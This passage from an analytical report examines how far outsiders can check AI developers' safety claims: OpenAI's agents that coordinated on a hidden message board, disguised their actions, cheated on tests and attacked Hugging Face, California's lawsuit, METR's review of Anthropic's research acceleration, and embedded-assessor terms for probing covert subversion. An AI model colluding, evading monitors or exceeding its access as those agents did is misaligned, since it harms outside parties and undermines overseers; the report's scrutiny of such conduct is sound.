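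The reports cover different subjects. Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' goals, how they cooperated and how they tried to disguise their actions. OpenAI covers the warnings from May onwards, its response and its plans. Most of what an outsider would want to know about OpenAI's safety posture is therefore in OpenAI's own report. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

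OpenAI discloses the facts frankly in its report but is gentler about blame. One heading says tests like ExploitGym took place "in a secure environment", though agents had taken over part of that environment in June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reader can accept the dates and decisions, which mostly embarrass OpenAI, while being more cautious about how the company characterises them.

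### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

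The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. If the state's account is accurate, the investigation has already revealed something OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. But the public has only that account, and it's unclear what counts as losing control.

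OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said that the company takes the problem seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The quoted parts of his statements to NPR and the Associated Press don't dispute the number. His point about other laboratories is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

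The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but has yet to prove them. At least one is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published timeline. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. This account is only slightly more favorable to OpenAI, since its staff had known since June that agents were misusing internal systems.

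#### What compulsory evidence could add

In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. A lawsuit could therefore provide evidence which OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation. The on-call staff could explain why they let the test continue on 27 June. Internal messages might show who knew about the message board in May, and why OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. The state could also ask for the full list of incidents, with the date OpenAI noticed each one.

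A subpoena is a legally binding demand for information, but it does not guarantee answers. Bonta's office served one on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says its subpoenas have so far yielded mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has responded to the requests, so a judge may have to settle the dispute.

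A lawsuit can also take years, and a settlement might end it before the public sees much. Courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential. The state will also be selective, presenting the documents that make OpenAI look worst. But unlike a system card, a lawsuit lets the other side present what was left out, and someone other than the two parties judges the result.

### Why counting incidents misleads

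As with METR's 44 incidents, the count of "more than 80" partly reflects how hard the developer searches and how much it reveals, so a developer that reports three incidents is not necessarily safer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its record would look cleaner if it hadn't.

Suppose one developer's agents cause 20 incidents, and the developer finds 90% of them and publishes all it finds. Another developer's agents cause 100 incidents, and that developer finds 10% of them and publishes half of those.

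| | Actual incidents | Found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Careless developer | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The careful developer has a fifth as many incidents as the careless one but publishes more than three times as many. Ranking the two by published incidents would put them in the wrong order and reward the careless developer for not looking for incidents.

The number of incidents also depends on the unit, since the Hugging Face attack could be one loss of control, or about 700 if each agent counts separately. Dividing by the number of runs helps compare a large developer with a small one, but it doesn't correct for poor detection. An agent that opened a forbidden web page also still counts the same as one that took over another company's servers.

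Independent searches can help estimate what a developer missed. Suppose outside researchers find ten incidents, eight of which are already on the developer's private list of 80. The developer has apparently found about 80% of its incidents, so the true total is around 100. If only two of the ten were on the list, the total would be more like 400. The estimate will be too low if outsiders and the developer both tend to find the most conspicuous cases, which seems likely. Still, it would be more informative about the quality of OpenAI's monitoring than the number 80 alone, and it needs only the kind of list that California is trying to obtain.

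Who noticed each incident first is also useful evidence, because a developer can't make itself look better on this measure by searching less. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, while OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach before Australia did.

### Were the earlier assessments too favourable?

The AI Safety Index had given OpenAI a C on evidence collected up to 3 June. By then OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for about three weeks, and an internal team had seen some of it. The reviewers could not have known this, because OpenAI didn't publish it until August. Their grade may have been a reasonable reading of a public record that lacked the most important facts.

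METR's Frontier Risk Report was closer to what happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a task or appear to have completed it, the same motive METR had found in earlier misbehaviour. That motive is less reassuring than it might seem, since agents trying to cheat on a test ended up attacking an outside company. The attack did not quite match the small rogue deployments METR had thought plausible, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and only their activities were unauthorised.

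OpenAI's response from 20 July is consistent with METR's view that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment going against a determined company. Within hours, OpenAI's staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, although they found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. This is a weak test of METR's view, however, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped around 12 July for reasons that the investigators never established.

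The assumption that OpenAI would treat the warnings as urgent failed, since in June the on-call staff had advised against stopping the test. METR had limited its finding to February and March, so the report was not wrong about July, but readers would have been wrong to take it as lasting reassurance. Even one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, devotes a section to what surprised her about the attack.

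OpenAI's own assurances were the least reliable. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. KPBS reports that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The incidents are a reason to lower the estimate for all four developers, but not a good reason to move OpenAI far below its closest rivals. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents too. Their failures are less well documented than OpenAI's, and the published details are too uneven to say whose safeguards were weakest.

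## Anthropic's claim about its research speed and METR's check of it

Outsiders learned how poorly OpenAI had contained its agents only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. An assessor with internal access can sometimes check a developer's claim before anything goes wrong. In autumn 2026, METR checked Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI made the work significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Scripps News, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's was about how quickly the models improve, so the two don't contradict each other.

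### Why research speed matters for safety

Safety staff need time to find out what a new model can do, build safeguards and test them. If models start to improve twice as fast, they advance as far in the six months it takes to build a safeguard as they used to in a year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, similarly wrote in his reply to METR that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the reply.

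The cause of the acceleration also matters. A company that speeds up by hiring people or buying chips has to keep doing so to keep speeding up. If AI does much of the research, each better model can help build the next one, and the acceleration may compound, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

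The acceleration is easy to miss from outside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

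### What each figure measures

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August claim compares the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go if staff had no AI. Nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI, so the company has to estimate the speed without it. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Since that is a minimum, it doesn't show whether the speed had doubled.

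METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026 on well-specified tasks, which have goals clear enough for software to grade the results. It then compared this with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old, for the period since October 2025, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, models that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19. The ratio includes every cause of faster progress, whether or not AI contributed.

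Anthropic also has an automation index, which measures who does the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, which outsiders can't redo without the internal records. A model might rate work done by a similar model too highly.

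Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The rise from under 1% is more informative than the figure itself, if Anthropic kept the same definition and rated the work the same way throughout.

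The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide speed. For example, if half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments to run and staff do everything else 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

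People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but self-reports are probably still unreliable. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median answer was 3 times for the change in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of the work. Controlled trials have also become harder to run. One developer in a more recent study told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish quickly, in case he had to do them without it. A trial that omits such tasks will tend to understate the benefit of AI.

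| Measure | Figure | What it compares | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI | Below 2 in August | Research with AI and the same research without it | Anthropic |
| Rate of capability improvement | About 2 in October | Progress now and progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Automation index | 26% in August | Work that Claude leads and all AI research work | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
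| Self-reported productivity | About 12 in October | What staff think they achieve with AI and without it | Anthropic's staff |

### Whether the findings conflict

Suppose that Anthropic's models now improve at 2.0 times the old rate, and that more computing power and staff alone would have raised it to 1.4 times the old rate. AI then accounts for the remaining factor of 2.0 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. In this example, METR's claim that the pace had doubled and Anthropic's claim that AI hadn't doubled it would both be correct.

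METR's own figures imply a larger role for AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and AI accounted for 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI's factor is then 2.0 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is still below 2. But METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3, which would make AI's factor about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

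These factors also leave out the help that AI was already giving before October 2025, whereas Anthropic compares its research speed with what it would be without AI. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period, the total factor at METR's central estimate would be 1.67 × 1.2, or about 2.0. The available figures are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic's total speedup was above or below 2.

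METR's 80% figure is in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. He calculates that accounting for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

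Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5, which is close to the 1.4 in the example above. If some of the extra labour came from new staff, AI's contribution would be smaller still.

His argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, whereas METR had access to some of the company's figures for computing power. Also, if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was an indirect cause of the progress that came from the chips. The total pace of progress matters more for judging how soon dangerous abilities might arrive than how much of it came from AI and how much from chips. That split does matter for policy, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours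 rules that restrict computing power for research.

The claims also refer to different dates. Anthropic's August report covered models it had in mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October, when more capable internal models were available. The speed-up could have been below 2x in July and above 2x by October.

METR's report therefore does not refute Anthropic's claim, but METR did think that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that thezvi quotes. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

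### The sentence missing from the August report

Anthropic gave METR both the public version of its August risk report and a private one, which allowed METR to compare them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

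METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Scripps News reports.

Anthropic's public wording accurately summarized its best estimate, and the company believed that any error was probably in the reassuring direction. It also admitted publicly that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register further improvement. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3, and would have reacted differently to a speed-up that was nearly 2 and might already be higher. Anthropic left out the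 fact that would have corrected this impression, and outsiders learned of it only because METR had seen both versions.

### How sure METR is

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to its preferred way of analysing the scores. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

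METR's headline figure could be too high for several reasons. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, while much valuable work is harder to define. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A new technique is one such cause, since it can speed up progress even if people do all the research. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

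The figure could also be too low if AI has recently begun to take over more of the research. Staff told METR that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but they described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the project, so it wasn't confident it had found them all.

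Brinsa says that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought the rate had roughly doubled, so at least some were not persuaded. This disagreement suggests that the private evidence supported more than one interpretation, even for people who had spent weeks with it, and that "about 2" is a majority judgement rather than a measurement.

### What Anthropic removed

METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal benchmark scores, training data, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some sensitive subjects. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work.

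METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. In the redaction statement for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its broadest conclusions freely but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

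The public report is thus closer to expert testimony than to a study that readers can check. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own prediction. But METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These are reasons for some caution, but it isn't clear that they would bias the estimate upward or downward.

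Bot Mutiny reports that METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have been good evidence of how willing Anthropic was to spend on safety. We can infer little about what METR would have found, because Anthropic may have had practical reasons for dropping the check.

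McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

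This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret. It is less convincing for a summary statistic that wouldn't help anyone copy them.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. An analysis of this kind is developer-written evidence, so it can't replace METR's check. It would add most if it gave a range for the speed-up due to AI alone, stated how that compared with the policy's threshold, and restored some of the evidence missing from METR's report. (He said METR's project was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded assessors.)

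### How to read a system card

The dispute over research speed suggests a way to read any system card or risk report. A reader can find the exact claim and the threshold it refers to, then look for how far apart they are. A developer might use "below the threshold" for a model that is nowhere near it or for one that may have recently crossed it. If the developer gives no number or range, the reader should assume a smaller margin than the wording implies.

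The measure and the choice of raters also matter. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support much of a conclusion about risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party conduct such surveys. This would remove one source of bias, although employees could still overestimate their own productivity.

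An estimate of research acceleration can change with the models it covers, even when the measure stays the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was 1.9 times because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A careful reader therefore checks an estimate for a date, a version name and any mention of more capable internal models.

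Readers can also easily misread safety results if they don't know whether the developer tested the model before or after adding safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results from both stages. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with a stolen or manipulated model, while testing with them shows whether the model reliably refuses dangerous requests.

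Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this on four models, all now obsolete. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. o1 and Gemini would have seemed equally safe from their refusals alone, though o1 would have been much more useful to an attacker who got around its safeguards.

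Comparing the card with the previous one shows which tests the developer has dropped. There is often an innocent explanation, such as models already scoring near the maximum. Redwood Research thought it would be reasonable for Anthropic to drop its staff survey if the company believed the survey was uninformative. But the developer should say why it dropped a test and what replaced it. Two reports can also be hard to compare because the question has changed. In February Anthropic's case depended on whether Claude could replace junior researchers, while in August the company asked whether AI had doubled the speed of research. AI could double the speed without replacing anyone, and METR had criticised the February argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

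### When an admission deserves extra weight

An admission against interest, meaning a statement that makes the speaker look worse, is usually stronger evidence than a flattering statement because few companies would invent one. Suppose 50% of developers whose monitoring failed would report the failure, while 1% of those whose monitoring worked would wrongly report one. The likelihood ratio for an admitted failure is then 50. Suppose also that 90% of developers with working monitoring would say it works, but so would 45% of those with failed monitoring. The likelihood ratio for that claim is only 2.

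In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but added that this "almost certainly" overstated the true gain in productivity. The caveat is credible because the number would have been better publicity without it. Its effect is limited, though, because it includes no better estimate and leaves readers with the number eight in mind.

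Some admissions do the company very little harm. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot, but METR had the right to disclose this and did so, so his concession told readers nothing new. Other admissions may help the company. Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering when METR's report came out, and investors might well be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. That gives the company a reason to exaggerate how much AI speeds up its research, but it also has a reason to understate it, because the speedup alarms people who worry about safety. Anthropic's agreement that AI speeds up its research is therefore not clearly against its interest.

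An admission is also good evidence only for the fact admitted. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with volunteering alarming information in August that it didn't have to disclose. He says the report moderately improved his view of the company, provided it was not silently omitting the worst. METR's comparison of the public and private versions is a reason to be careful about assuming that condition holds.

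## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's check of Anthropic's research speed was one project on one question. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made a broader promise to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems or staff. Someone who is present while a model is being developed can notice things the developer would not think to report or would prefer to leave out. How much this helps depends on the terms of the arrangement, which vary widely between assessors.

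### The promises and the negotiations

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers to give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The assessors would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and judge whether its models were aligned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same kind of access that day. By then, the summer's incidents had made both companies' safeguards a public issue.

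Both companies also promised that assessors could speak freely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". These phrases are vague enough that a developer could respect an assessor's editorial independence and still remove most of the evidence from the report.

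Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the assessors at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

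The sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic said that the story didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that assessors it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new assessors, it reserved the right to approve their reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of any report. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let assessors disclose whether there were major redactions.

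### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval.

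Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed beforehand, but it can't otherwise veto what METR publishes. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic had broader power over METR's separate project on research speed, but removals under the new categories could still keep a lot from readers. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly, and METR needed that kind of information to explain its estimate of research speed.

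Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement.

Other assessors at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers:

- Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
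- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule that developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, because a developer that has to approve a report can block its publication. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

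### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had given outsiders access before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed there. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring.

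OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. The two organisations were also investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI during some of the same weeks, and their report on that attack did include a statement about redactions.

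The pilot therefore didn't follow the practice that OpenAI described to Reuters as standard. There may be an innocent reason, such as OpenAI having drawn up the agreement before it settled on a policy. Even so, a reader should look for the terms of each report rather than rely on a developer's description of its usual rules. METR and Redwood said they expected future assessments to be more transparent.

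### The agreements side by side

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

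Anthropic had named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded assessor on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

| Assessor and developer | Question examined | Time and team | Systems seen | Staff and internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Four months, six people | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff, no internal messages |
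| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in the largest training run, and what did OpenAI's monitors miss? | Unclear | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Contact with staff unclear, no internal messages |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, team size unclear | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Pre-approved staff, no internal messages |
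| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes wrong inside models during training? | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works for OpenAI's researchers, no internal messages |
| METR at Anthropic | How great are the risks, and how sound are the company's practices? | Six people, no published end date | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Staff may share information freely, with exceptions |
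| Accenture at Anthropic | How do models behave, and do their safeguards work? | Investment planned over five years, team size unclear | Promised access like an employee's, details unsettled | Promised direct contact with staff |

The financial and publication terms differ just as much.

| Assessor and developer | Who pays | Other business with the developer | Right to publish | Right to explain redactions |
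|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Two reports, without confidential information | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, which takes no money from AI companies | Free use of models | Unclear | OpenAI says assessors can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Unclear | Controls its report, but can publish nothing on internal-only models | Can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
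| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Will publish some findings as the work proceeds | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Free use of models | No veto, redactions only in fixed categories | Can say whether redactions were justified |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group | Anthropic reserves approval over new assessors' reports | Unclear |

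METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. OpenAI picked the largest one, which made it harder to choose a flattering example. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. One run can't represent the whole company, and treating it as if it could is the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

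Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious omission because outsiders know least about internal deployment. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least put pressure on the company. Transluce is unusually frank about these limits in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment for early 2027.

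Goodfire is hardly an assessor in the same sense, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but if Goodfire helps debug a model, it is poorly placed to tell the public how well the debugging went.

### Apollo's terms, one by one

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will cover training in one report and the other three claims in another. Announcing the questions in advance serves part of the same purpose as the trial plans that drug companies file with the FDA, because readers would notice if the report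 on internal use never appeared.

But the claims are less exact than a trial's primary outcome, because "strong" tests could mean many things. The claims also depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence that no model attempted subversion.

#### Redactions

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of omission of unfavourable results that distorted the journal literature on antidepressants. Unfavourable findings about OpenAI should therefore reach the public, although readers may have to accept them without seeing the evidence.

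This rule is harder to apply when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential, which is probably common. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. Suppose Apollo found that a training method had rewarded models for hiding their mistakes. OpenAI could truthfully call the method a trade secret, and outsiders could not tell why it had removed the description.

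Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they limit readers' ability to assess them, so OpenAI can't remove the support for an important conclusion and leave the report looking complete. But readers still can't see the redacted evidence, and have to trust Apollo's judgement of how much it matters.

#### Questions Apollo cannot assess

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds could justify withholding a great deal. In return, Apollo will list the questions it could not assess.

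Such a list prevents readers from mistaking an untested claim for one that passed. It would have helped the reader who saw five passes and didn't know whether there had been ten tests. But Apollo can list only the gaps it knows about.

Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This record is useful because, unlike a redaction statement, it covers material that the assessor knew about but never received.

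#### Pre-approved employees

Talking to OpenAI staff should make Apollo less dependent on documents, which rarely explain why someone made a decision or ignored a warning. But Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of employees can matter. Suppose ten of 500 relevant employees know about a serious problem, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 500 at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 knows about it is about 34%. The chance would be higher if a company sincerely picked its best-informed people, and lower if it avoided its critics.

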